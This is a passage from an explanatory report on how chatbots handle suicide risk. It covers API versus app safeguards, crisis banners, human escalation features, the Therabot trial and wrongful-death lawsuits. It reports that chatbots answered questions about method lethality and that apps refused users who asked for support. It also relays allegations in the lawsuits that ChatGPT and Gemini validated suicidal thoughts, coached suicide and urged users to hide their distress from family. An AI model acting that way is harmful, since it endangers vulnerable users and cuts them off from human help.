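An app can add a great deal of protection, but it doesn't always. Claude and Grok produced almost three-quarters of the direct API answers at the highest risk level, and their apps blocked or redirected nearly all of them. Gemini's app was more direct than its API on high-risk questions. ChatGPT's app was less direct than its API on high-risk questions but slightly more direct on very-high-risk ones.

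Six questions were at the highest level. Even through the API, without an app, no model directly answered the three that asked most openly for help with an attempt. All 743 direct API answers at that level came from the other three. Training seems to have dealt with the plainest requests, leaving the app to catch more of the less obvious ones.

It is hard to tell whether a filter, the system prompt or some other feature of an app changed the replies, since any of them could have had the same effect. Anthropic and xAI, which makes Grok, publish their chatbots' system prompts, but Cantor and colleagues found that OpenAI and Meta did not. Other layers of the apps were also largely undisclosed.

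### A direct answer can be a good one

Cantor and colleagues classified replies to questions about suicide as direct or indirect, but did not measure whether they were dangerous. If someone says they are having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice, a reply that tells them to call a helpline is direct because it answers the question, while a refusal that gives no useful help is indirect.

When someone disclosed suicidal thoughts and asked for advice, Grok always responded directly through the API but never in the app. The app's lower rate of direct responses is not an improvement in safety here, and may mean that the person received less help. Across all five models, the apps also responded directly less often to questions seeking support or therapeutic guidance (72.4%, compared with 91.2% through the API).

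Even a high-risk question can deserve a direct answer. For example, one person who felt out of options asked whether suicide might ever be justified. A compassionate no, followed by a question about what had happened, would probably count as direct, but so would a reply that agreed it might be.

The study's best evidence of danger comes from questions about the lethality of different methods, where specific information could help someone hurt themselves. The models gave direct answers to 47.7% of these questions through the API and 23.9% in the apps. Cantor and colleagues consider these questions their main safety concern, but they did not score how harmful each answer was, so the percentages aren't rates of harmful replies.

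Among direct answers to high-risk and very-high-risk questions, 73.9% in the apps and 64.4% through the API also mentioned a crisis service or a mental-health professional. Some replies therefore included both harmful information and a referral to help.

### Why Transluce found little difference

Transluce reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in August 2026. It found that, apart from resource banners, models were not generally safer in consumer apps than through the developer interface. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had given Transluce special access to study the two routes.

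The studies disagree partly because they compared different companies. Transluce's special access did not cover xAI or Meta, whose apps made a large difference in the study by Cantor and colleagues. That study's results for ChatGPT and Gemini are much closer to Transluce's conclusion. At the two highest risk levels combined, the two gave direct answers in 33% of API responses and 34% of app responses. ChatGPT was somewhat less direct in its app and Gemini somewhat more, so the differences nearly cancelled out.

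Claude's results need another explanation, because its app was far less direct. The studies measured different behaviour. Cantor and colleagues sent a single explicit question, which is relatively easy for a filter to catch. Transluce simulated whole conversations and scored 14 behaviours, including several that don't involve factual questions. A filter that blocks information about methods might not stop a story that resembles the user's own situation, or a reply that strengthens a delusion. An app could therefore be much safer on the first measure without being safer on the others.

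Cantor and colleagues classified the text of each reply, so they would have counted a direct answer as direct even if a banner appeared beside it. Transluce considered banners separately and found them to be an advantage of the apps. The studies also used different model versions, and companies can change an app without announcing it.

These explanations fit the published results, but neither study tested them. Researchers could test them by asking the models in Transluce's study the 30 questions through both routes, and by running Transluce's longer conversations in the Grok and Meta apps. Together, the two studies suggest that apps can do a lot to stop explicit requests for dangerous information but may do little about harm that builds up through a conversation.

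The difference between routes also affects how to read earlier tests. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found the highest rate of harmful replies in Grok 4 Fast, which they tested through an API. Grok's app may have been safer than that result suggests, since the next version was much stricter in the app than through the API.

### Products built on someone else's model

Developers use these interfaces to build mental-health chatbots, homework tools and video games. Cantor and colleagues give the example of a child who tells a game character about suicidal thoughts. The game's maker may never have expected such a conversation or planned a response.

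A banner is part of an app's screen, and the developer interface supplies only the model's output, so the game will have no banner unless its maker builds one. This is the clearest risk for third-party products because it exists whichever of the two studies is right about filters. If banners are the main advantage of a company's own app, a product built on the same model lacks that advantage by default.

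Developers can add other protections. Ash has its own classifier and banner, and SonderMind filters both users' messages and the chatbot's replies. In June 2026, SonderMind published 300 test scenarios that other developers can use to adjust their filters. Cantor and colleagues expect that results for products with their own system prompts would usually fall between those for the API and the app. They question whether small developers can build adequate safeguards without clinical expertise or the resources of a large AI company.

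The choice of model also matters. With nothing added by the developer, GPT-5.3 would have given almost no direct answers to the very-high-risk questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have answered them directly almost half the time. But a developer could not safely treat the choice as permanent, because a newer version may answer more directly, as GPT-5.1 did compared with GPT-5.

Fixes may not reach third-party products either. Anthropic fixed Claude Fable 5, for example, largely by changing the instructions in its own app. Anthropic applies no default system prompt to API use, according to Cantor and colleagues, so another company using the model would have needed to write similar instructions itself. That company's users could have kept receiving the weaker replies after Anthropic's own users stopped receiving them.

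Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* reports that therapy apps were frequently no safer than general-purpose chatbots, and rates the popular app Wysa an "unacceptable" risk. Apps that included licensed professionals did better. Seattle's Child, reporting on the same assessment, attributes the better results of two of them, Alongside and Sonar, to deliberate choices about what their AI should and shouldn't do, not to the underlying models. That fits the evidence from the developer interfaces, where the same model behaved very differently in different products. But this comparison covers only a few apps that differed in many ways, so it can't show which choice helped most.

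### When the banner gives the wrong country's number

A crisis banner can appear at the right moment and still be useless if it gives another country's number, as happened when Dana, in Leeds, was shown 988. A developer might make this mistake by testing the product in one country and selling it in others.

The evidence on wrong numbers comes mostly from chatbots' replies, not banners. In the study by Pichowicz and colleagues, most of the chatbots that suggested emergency care gave a wrong number. How often banners do this is unknown. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked only whether ChatGPT Health showed a banner with the American number, so their results don't show what a user outside the United States would have received.

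The right crisis line should be easier to show in a banner than in a model's reply, because an app can often estimate the user's country from the internet connection or the phone's settings, while a model may have to infer it from the conversation. The app's estimate can be wrong for someone who is travelling or using a VPN, so the banner should let the user change the country. If the app has no reliable location, it can link to an international directory or list several countries' services with clear labels. One reply in the study by Cantor and colleagues listed services this way, giving 988 for the United States and Canada and 111 for the United Kingdom.

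## Connecting the user with a person

Even if the chatbot had given Dana the number for Samaritans, she would have had to ring a stranger at midnight. A product can also connect the user to a crisis line, alert someone the user knows, have company staff read the conversation, or operate under a clinician's supervision. The stronger measures give another person more chance to act, but they cost more and reveal more of what the user wrote.

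| Kind of help | What triggers it | Who acts | How fast | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline number | The model or a classifier detects risk | The user | When the user calls | The user doesn't call |
| Live transfer | The user accepts an offer or presses a button | A crisis-line counsellor | Depends on the queue | The user gives up waiting |
| Alert to a contact or parent | A classifier flags the chat and staff confirm it | A friend or relative | Review time plus the contact's delay | No contact is set up, or the contact is asleep |
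| Staff review | A classifier flags the chat | A company employee | Within an hour, as OpenAI's target | Staff can read but not help directly |
| Clinician monitoring | A classifier or the clinician notices risk | The care team | At once, if someone is on duty | Nobody is on duty |

### Helplines and live transfers

How often a chatbot offers a number depends on what the user writes. Nepal and colleagues found a referral in nearly every first reply to an explicit disclosure of suicidal thoughts. Results were worse in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), which used a wider range of messages, including some about self-harm and eating disorders. The institute, part of Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT before and after OpenAI launched special settings for users aged 13 to 17 in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis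 referrals the institute thought necessary.

*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that in the same tests, when clinical reviewers thought a message called for a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of replies before the launch and 23% afterwards. After the launch, it also referred users to a specific kind of professional less often, but urged them to talk to a trusted adult more often. A 13-year-old may be more willing to talk to an adult at home than to call a hotline, so the drop in hotline referrals may overstate what users lost.

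People who do call a crisis line tend to feel better by the end of the call. *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes* (Gould, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight American centres. Callers became significantly less suicidal during the call, and their hopelessness and psychological pain continued to ease over the following weeks. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many would have improved anyway, and only 35% of the callers took part in the follow-up.

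The evidence for safety planning is stronger. Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018) studied 1,640 suicidal patients at emergency departments for American veterans. In some hospitals, staff wrote a safety plan with each patient and then phoned at least twice to check on them. Over six months, 3.0% of these patients showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3% of those who received usual care at other hospitals. The researchers did not assign patients at random. They also tested the plan and the phone calls together, whereas a chatbot that helps a user fill in a safety plan provides only the plan.

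A live transfer is faster for the user than finding and dialling a number. Therabot, a research chatbot from Dartmouth College, has a button that connects the user to 988, the Crisis Text Line or 911. This falls short of a warm handoff because nobody introduces the user to the counsellor. A fuller version would ask the user's permission to pass on a short summary and keep the chat open until the counsellor answered. The evidence that warm handoffs work comes from clinics, where a clinician makes the introduction, so software may not achieve the same benefit.

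Automatic transfers could also overwhelm crisis lines. If one in ten of the 1.2 million people a week in OpenAI's 2025 estimate accepted a transfer, crisis lines around the world would receive 120,000 extra contacts a week from one product. If the chatbot connected users without asking, false alarms would add many more, and callers in immediate danger would wait behind people who never wanted to call. Letting users decide whether to accept a transfer would avoid much of this.

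### ChatGPT's trusted contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional feature that can alert someone the user has chosen in advance. An adult user enters one person's details in the settings, and that person has a week to accept. If automated monitoring detects talk of suicide that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with the contact themselves.

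A small team of trained reviewers then reads the conversation. If they agree that the danger may be serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. The message says that suicide came up in a worrying way and asks the contact to check in, but includes nothing the user wrote. OpenAI aims to complete each review in under an hour. The feature is unavailable in work and school accounts. OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* tells users that the feature is not an emergency service and that they should not rely on it alone.

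In September 2026, an NPR reporter tried to find out how users learn about the feature. According to *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the reporter, her editor and several other users had never received a notice about it, and a colleague who opened a new account did not get one either. When the colleague asked about the feature by voice, the chatbot suggested that she was thinking of another app and corrected itself only after the reporter insisted. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice conversations, and that in typed ones ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when it detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress.

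By then it may be too late to help that night, because the feature does nothing until the contact accepts. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, said it would be ideal to offer it to all users before any emergency. In focus groups run by the nonprofit Now Matters Now, participants with experience of suicidal crises also liked the idea of choosing someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

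Dana might never have chosen a contact. The obvious choice is her sister, whom she believes she is wearing out. A therapist could discuss that belief with her and help her choose someone. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide-prevention clinic, told NPR that a chatbot can't replicate that process. For people who have nobody to name, the feature can't alert anyone.

OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. To judge the feature, outsiders would need to know how many users have an active contact, how many alerts ChatGPT sends, how often the reviewers meet the one-hour target, and what contacts do after receiving an alert. It would also help to know how many users stop writing once ChatGPT warns them about an alert. There is good evidence that human connection protects people, but so far none that these alerts produce that connection.

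A large company could at least afford staff review on this scale. If one in twenty of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's estimate had a trusted contact and wrote something that triggered a review, staff would have 60,000 conversations to read each week, or about 357 an hour. At ten minutes each, that would require about 60 reviewers on duty at all times, or roughly 250 full-time staff. False alarms would add to the work, but it would still be manageable.

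### Alerts to parents

OpenAI introduced a similar alert for parents in September 2025. The parent and teenager must first link their accounts. Jackson (2025) reported in *ChatGPT's New Parental Controls Include Notifications About Self-Harm* that automated detection then flags possible self-harm and sends the exchange to specially trained staff.

The Youth AI Safety Institute found that these alerts often did not arrive. Its testers opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked them to parent accounts and explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, sometimes for up to an hour. No parent account received an alert. Fowler, writing for the institute, reports four alerts across its wider testing, all from accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive subjects. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026)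 gives a lower count, probably for only part of the testing. Calculating a failure rate from either count would require knowing how many of the conversations should have produced an alert.

OpenAI disputed the findings. After the tests, it disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account. That could explain why many of the new accounts produced no alerts, although Fowler writes that some failures occurred well after that period. The institute suspects that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. But its older accounts had also been linked for longer, so the results can't separate the two explanations. A better test would link new accounts and wait several days before mentioning suicide.

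Even that test would not show whether the classifier had missed the danger or the staff had read the conversation and decided against an alert. Either way, a parent who links accounts tonight because they are worried about their child would not get the immediate protection they could reasonably expect.

The system also has to know that the user is a teenager. The institute's testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults, with many hints that the user was a child. ChatGPT never switched these accounts to the teen settings, even after testers wrote that they were 13. (The institute receives funding from some of the companies whose products it rates, but says it controls its own results.)

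### The Therabot trial

Clinicians can do more than company staff because they can talk to the user. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports the best-known example. The researchers recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly gave 106 access to Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The app prompted users every day for four weeks, then remained available without prompts for another four.

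Among Therabot's users, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51%, symptoms of anxiety by 31%, and concerns about weight and body image by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). These figures compare users with their own earlier scores, but people on the waiting list improved too. After eight weeks, average depression scores had fallen by 7.9 points on a 27-point scale among users and by 4.2 points among people on the waiting list. The difference between the groups was about 0.8 to 0.9 standard deviations for depression, about 0.8 for anxiety and 0.6 to 0.8 for eating disorders. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 a large effect.

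In the Therabot trial, trained clinicians and researchers reviewed the chatbot's replies and contacted participants to correct bad ones. A separate model checked messages for signs of a crisis. Hepburn reports in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* that when it found any, a button for crisis services flashed on the screen, and a member of the care team called or texted the participant to assess the danger and arrange more care if necessary. Meanwhile, Therabot kept replying, even if the participant ignored the button and didn't answer the phone. Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, said he would much rather people continued with something they were already willing to use.

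Some of these flags were false alarms, triggered by people who had thoughts of death but didn't intend to act on them. A phone call can establish whether someone intends to act, which a classifier can't. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts, and another 13 times to correct inappropriate replies such as medical advice.

Other researchers have since cited the trial as evidence of safety without mentioning these interventions. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, for example, says the trial noted no adverse events. That may be accurate under a narrow definition, but staff had to intervene 28 times among 106 people in eight weeks.

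The trial also excluded some of the people at greatest risk. Its registry entry, Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*, rules out people in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis. The 2026 review discussed below describes the exclusions more broadly, as suicidal ideation and severe depression. The registry's wording fits the results better, since some participants expressed suicidal thoughts during the trial. Such exclusions are common. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy* notes that chatbot studies mostly involve mild to moderate depression and anxiety.

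The trial measured the effect of a chatbot together with the staff who monitored it, so the results don't carry over to a product that nobody monitors. Without the staff, the chatbot's mistakes with 13 people, or in 13 conversations, would have gone uncorrected, and the participants in the 15 safety cases would have had only a button. Some of the benefit may also have come from knowing that clinicians were paying attention, which a comparison with a waiting list can't rule out. The trial was far too small to measure rare harms. Even if none of the 106 users had attempted suicide, the true rate could still have been almost 3%.

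Michael Heinz, the first author, also concluded that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health". He said that a study team must be able to intervene, possibly right away, when a patient expresses suicidal thoughts.

Reading every reply is practical in a trial but not in a mass-market product. Therabot's users sent an average of 260 messages each. If a clinician spent ten seconds on each reply, one user would take about 43 minutes over four weeks, which a clinic could manage. A million users would need about 4,500 full-time clinicians. Reviewing only flagged conversations would need far fewer people but would miss whatever the classifier missed.

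### How common human oversight is

*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies of purpose-built and clinical chatbots from 11 countries. It describes some form of human oversight in seven of the studies, and most of the others reported none while people were using the chatbot. The oversight varied greatly. Clinicians supervised all of Therabot's replies, and counsellors watched VCounselor's replies in real time. Clinicians also supervised Limbic Care, which was used within group therapy in Britain's National Health Service. ComPeer's research team only kept in touch with participants.

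Many studies also had no good plan for a crisis. They usually directed people to a helpline, and three gave only general advice to seek help in an emergency. One app, Clare R, blocked further use once it detected a safety concern, which is the opposite of Therabot's approach.

Five of the 21 studies excluded people because of suicidal ideation, and only two formally monitored adverse events. A study may therefore report no serious harm because its participants were at low risk or because harm was not formally monitored. The *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* pilot did plan for immediate human follow-up after any mention of self-harm. However, no alerts about harmful content from the chatbot occurred during the study, so it offers little evidence about how well staff would have handled one.

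The review covers published research up to July 2025 and includes few commercial products, which may have safeguards that their makers haven't described. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider review by trained staff ideal for handling a crisis, but they doubt that anyone could review every message outside a trial. They suggest using classifiers to pick out the conversations people should read.

### What escalation can cost the user

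An unnecessary alert is more serious than an unnecessary banner because it can't be taken back. If Dana had been writing about a character in a novel, her sister would still have learned that she had discussed suicide with a chatbot. Adults choose their contact, but a teenager's alert goes to a parent, which could make matters worse if the parent is violent or is part of the reason for the distress. Human review reduces these mistakes, but reviewers see only the text and can't ask the user what they meant.

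Review also means that a stranger reads what the user wrote. OpenAI tells users who have a trusted contact before it sends a conversation for this review. That is fairer than doing it secretly, but users may write less next time because of the warning. The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues found that some people already use chatbots because they fear how a professional would respond. If users come to expect that a disclosure will lead to a phone call, the police or a hospital admission, those with the most to lose may stop disclosing first. How many would stop is unknown.

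Company records can also reach the authorities. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests from governments for user data between January and June 2026, along with 146 other requests for content. The emergency requests are very few compared with the number of people who discuss suicide with ChatGPT, and many may have involved other kinds of emergencies. The figure also excludes cases where OpenAI contacted the authorities first, so it doesn't measure how often conversations lead to police visits.

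A product can avoid these problems by not collecting users' identities, but then it can't send anyone to help them. *Development and evaluation of LLM-based suicide intervention chatbot* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot for people with suicidal thoughts that requires no registration and asks users not to share their names or contact details. The chatbot is instructed to promise confidentiality except in urgent safety situations, but in those situations it would have no name or number to pass on. Twenty psychology professionals gave it an average of 6 out of 7 for overall satisfaction, but they were playing the part of users, so their ratings don't show whether it helps someone in danger.

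### A company's duties and a clinician's

Clinicians face the same conflict between privacy and safety, and their professions have rules for it. A therapist keeps what a patient says confidential but may share it to prevent serious harm. Good practice is to explain that limit at the start, ask for the patient's agreement when possible, and share only what the other person needs to know. OpenAI's trusted contact feature follows much of this practice. The user agrees in advance and gets a warning before any alert, and the transcript stays private.

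The two differ more in their duty of care. A clinician who judges that a patient is in serious danger has to assess the danger, help keep the patient safe and arrange follow-up. OpenAI presents its feature as optional support and tells users to call emergency services if they are worried about their safety. That description is reasonable, because OpenAI often knows little about where a user is and its staff have never met them. But once a trained reviewer has read the conversation and concluded that the danger may be serious, the company knows about a possible danger that perhaps nobody else is aware of.

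Suppose Dana had named her sister, and the alert arrived while her sister was asleep with her phone off. A clinician who couldn't reach the sister would be expected to try Dana herself, then someone else, and to check the next day that Dana was safe. OpenAI's published steps end when the alert is sent.

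## Deaths, lawsuits and the question of cause

Some people have died by suicide after confiding in a chatbot, and some of their families have sued the company that made it. Whether the chatbot caused a death depends on what the person would have done if it had replied differently, or if they had never used one. The conversation log can't establish this because it records only what the person wrote and how the chatbot replied.

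Most public accounts of these deaths come from complaints, the documents in which plaintiffs set out their claims. Plaintiffs' lawyers choose which messages to quote, and companies are just as selective when they answer. (Anyone who finds these accounts distressing can call or text 988 in the United States and Canada, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the United Kingdom and Ireland.)

### Sophie Rottenberg

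Sophie Rottenberg had left a job in public health policy and was looking for another when she began to complain of anxiety and poor sleep in the autumn of 2024. By late November she was calling it depression. She died in early February 2025, at 29. Her parents knew she was struggling, but neither they nor the therapist she was seeing knew she was suicidal. Months later, her best friend looked through her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which had been playing a therapist called Harry.

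Rottenberg's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, gave NPR the log of her daughter's conversation with ChatGPT. The record is better than in most cases because a reporter has had the full log and neither side was preparing for a trial. ChatGPT recommended the 988 helpline, but nobody knows whether Rottenberg contacted it.

Reiley believes the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. That is possible, since a chatbot that is available all night may relieve some of the pressure to tell a friend. But McHugh and colleagues' meta-analysis suggests that people also hid suicidal thoughts before chatbots existed. It is unclear whether Rottenberg would have told her therapist, or anyone else, if she had not used ChatGPT.

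Her parents decided not to sue OpenAI. A company spokesperson told NPR that ChatGPT is trained to recognise warning signs, including ones that emerge over time, and to connect people with local crisis services. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins disagreed that such tools connect people with those services. She said someone who intends to die needs a person who is trained to assess the risk and can get them into care.

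### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high-school student in California, died on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, in what their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), calls the first wrongful-death suit against the company. The alleged errors are all errors of commission. According to the complaint, the model GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent on it, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him information that contributed to his death.

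The complaint also alleges, according to Fortune (2025), that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the family's claim that OpenAI was already using the same technology to block requests for copyrighted material. If this is true, the classifier worked, but its flags led to no useful response. Ending the conversation could have left a suicidal teenager alone, though. Alerting a parent might have helped more, but OpenAI did not introduce parental alerts until September.

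In October 2025, the family amended the complaint, changing the accusation from recklessness to intentional misconduct. *News Alert* (2025), a summary from the plaintiffs' side, states that OpenAI twice removed suicide-prevention safeguards before Adam's death to increase engagement, and cites the company's policy documents.

In its November answer, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said that Adam's full chat history shows it "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Claims Journal, 2025). In OpenAI's account, the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and he told it that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. He also told it that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms, which prohibit using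 ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm (PolitiFact). Whatever its legal weight, this last argument is weak on safety grounds, because OpenAI knows that many suicidal people use ChatGPT and can't expect a clause in its terms to keep them away.

The figure of 100 referrals doesn't show how many messages Adam sent about suicide, or what else ChatGPT wrote in the same replies. Transluce found that a single reply from later models can both urge a user to seek support and supply something dangerous. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the complaint quoted only selected parts of the chats. The Decoder noted that OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so outsiders can't check either side's selection.

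The case is still pending. In February 2026, a California court coordinated it with 11 others under one judge (National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026)). Five of the eight cases in the motion for coordination were wrongful-death claims over people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). By December, the group had grown to 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

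A central dispute in these suits is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If it is a product, the families can use strict product liability, which would require them to prove that a defect caused the harm but not that OpenAI was careless. If it is a service, they would still have to prove what caused the harm.

A federal court may reach some of the same questions first. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, as the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported.

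### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died in February 2024 at 14. He had been using companion characters on Character.AI. That October, Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in a Florida federal court, accusing Google of helping to develop the technology. She later told a Senate subcommittee that she was the first person in the United States to bring a wrongful-death suit against an AI company over a child's suicide (Garcia, 2025).

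The alleged failure is in how the chatbots' relationship with the user was designed, more than in any single reply. According to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025), the complaint alleged that Character.AI programmed its chatbots to present themselves as a real person, a licensed psychotherapist and an adult lover. Garcia argued that her son's attachment to the chatbots led to his death. Character Technologies denied the allegations. The companies asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing in part that a chatbot's output is constitutionally protected speech.

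In May 2025, the judge let most of the claims proceed, including wrongful death, and dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress (Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025)). At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether the law would offer a remedy if they were. The ruling therefore did not address what caused the death, though some people have taken it as a finding against Character.AI.

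No jury will now decide that unless the case reopens. In January 2026, the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and the plaintiffs in four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas (ABC 17 News). The terms were not public, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the two sides 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The settlement is poor evidence either way, because companies settle weak claims to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial, as well as strong claims they expect to lose.

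### Gavalas v. Google

Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died on 2 October 2025 after about two months of conversations with Gemini. His father sued Google in a California federal court in March 2026. The complaint alleges that Gemini drew Gavalas into a delusion about an imagined war, that he scouted a possible violent mission as part of it, and that Gemini then coached his suicide. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*, Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

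Google's defence resembles OpenAI's in the Raine case. In each case, the company's account and the family's could both be true. A chatbot can give a helpline number in one reply and go back to the delusion in the next, and a user who believes the delusion may think the number is part of it.

Edelson PC, which also represents the Gavalas family, wrote in May 2026 that courts were still working through the threshold legal questions in cases like these. In November, the parents of a girl who was 13 brought another suit against Google (Euronews, *Parents sue Google after 13-year-old allegedly used AI to plan suicide*, 2026). Her lawyers allege in *Emma v. Google* (EdTech Law Center, 2026) that Gemini diagnosed her with severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress from her family. She came across the chatbot in Google search and used it on a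 school laptop, and the lawyers say that neither the school nor her parents received an alert. Her claims are for injury, not wrongful death.

### The states' lawsuits

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and its suit also named the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Florida's attorney general had also opened a criminal investigation (Rinkerman, 2026). On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits.

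The eight October suits mainly accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was not. Suicide is one of several examples of harm, alongside violence, dangerous medical advice and delusions (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). According to the complaints, ChatGPT promoted suicide, assisted with it or failed to discourage it. These accusations differ greatly in seriousness, since a chatbot that failed to discourage suicide might only have given a weak reply. OpenAI responded that it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policy.

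The eight states that sued OpenAI coordinated their suits and share lawyers, and large passages of their complaints are identical. They did not carry out eight separate investigations of ChatGPT's effect on suicide. In general, a state that alleges deception has to show that a company misled consumers, but does not have to prove what caused any particular death. The states could therefore win without settling the question of cause in the Raine case. Their suits might still produce useful evidence if the courts order OpenAI to hand over its internal safety tests.

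### What it takes to show cause

In most American negligence cases, the plaintiff must show that the harm probably would not have happened without the defendant's wrongdoing, though the wrongdoing doesn't have to be the only cause. Suicide cases are harder for plaintiffs because courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which relieves the defendant of responsibility. Courts make exceptions, for example when the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide, as a psychiatric hospital does.

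Whether the wrongdoing caused a death depends on which act counts as the wrongdoing. If it was offering the chatbot to teenagers at all, the question is whether Adam Raine would have died had he never used it. If it was removing a safeguard, as the amended complaint alleges, the question is whether he would have died using the same chatbot with the safeguard in place. The answers could differ, because a teenager might have died without any chatbot but lived if the chatbot had alerted his parents. Engineers could restore the safeguard and replay the conversation to find out what ChatGPT would have written, but that would not show what Adam would have done next.

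Companies often point to a user's earlier mental illness. It is relevant, because someone who has had suicidal thoughts for years was at higher risk before they opened the app. But most people with such thoughts don't die by suicide, so earlier illness can't explain by itself why a particular person died in a particular week. It may also make a person more susceptible to harm from a bad reply, so either side in a lawsuit can use the same medical history as evidence.

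The cause of a death can be uncertain even when the person had no known history of mental illness. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family of Mathias Habib, says that the 15-year-old had no history of mental-health problems before he died in April 2026, and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If so, earlier illness is a less likely explanation, but it can't be ruled out, because families often don't know what a teenager is going through. Even Rottenberg's therapist did not know that she was suicidal. There may also have been other influences that don't appear in the chat log, such as bullying, a break-up, alcohol or another website.

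Statistics can help with groups of people but may be little help to one family. Imagine 100,000 people with similar histories, of whom 100 would die by suicide within a year if they had no chatbot. Suppose that a badly designed chatbot raised the number to 150. It would have caused 50 deaths, but for any one of the 150 families, the probability that the chatbot made the difference would be one in three. The general formula is

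probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

where RR, the relative risk, is the death rate with the chatbot divided by the rate without it. (This assumes that the chatbot protected nobody in the group and did not simply bring some deaths forward.) The probability passes one half only if the chatbot more than doubles the risk. A chatbot could therefore cause many deaths while no family could prove its case from statistics alone. The family would need evidence about the individual, such as a clear change in the person's thinking after a particular reply.

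It is even harder to prove that an omission caused a death, because the plaintiff has to show that a better reply would have prevented it. In the study by Stanley and colleagues, suicidal behaviour was less common among patients who received a safety plan and follow-up calls (3.0%, against 5.3% with usual care). If the intervention explains the whole difference, it prevented about 43% of the cases (2.3 ÷ 5.3). That is a large benefit, but it falls just short of showing that the intervention would "more likely than not" have prevented suicidal behaviour in a particular patient who went without it. A chatbot's reply without follow-up calls would probably prevent fewer cases.

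Courts use this standard of proof to decide who should pay compensation. Hospitals correct dangerous procedures on much weaker evidence, often after a near miss, and chatbot companies can do the same.

### What the number of cases can show

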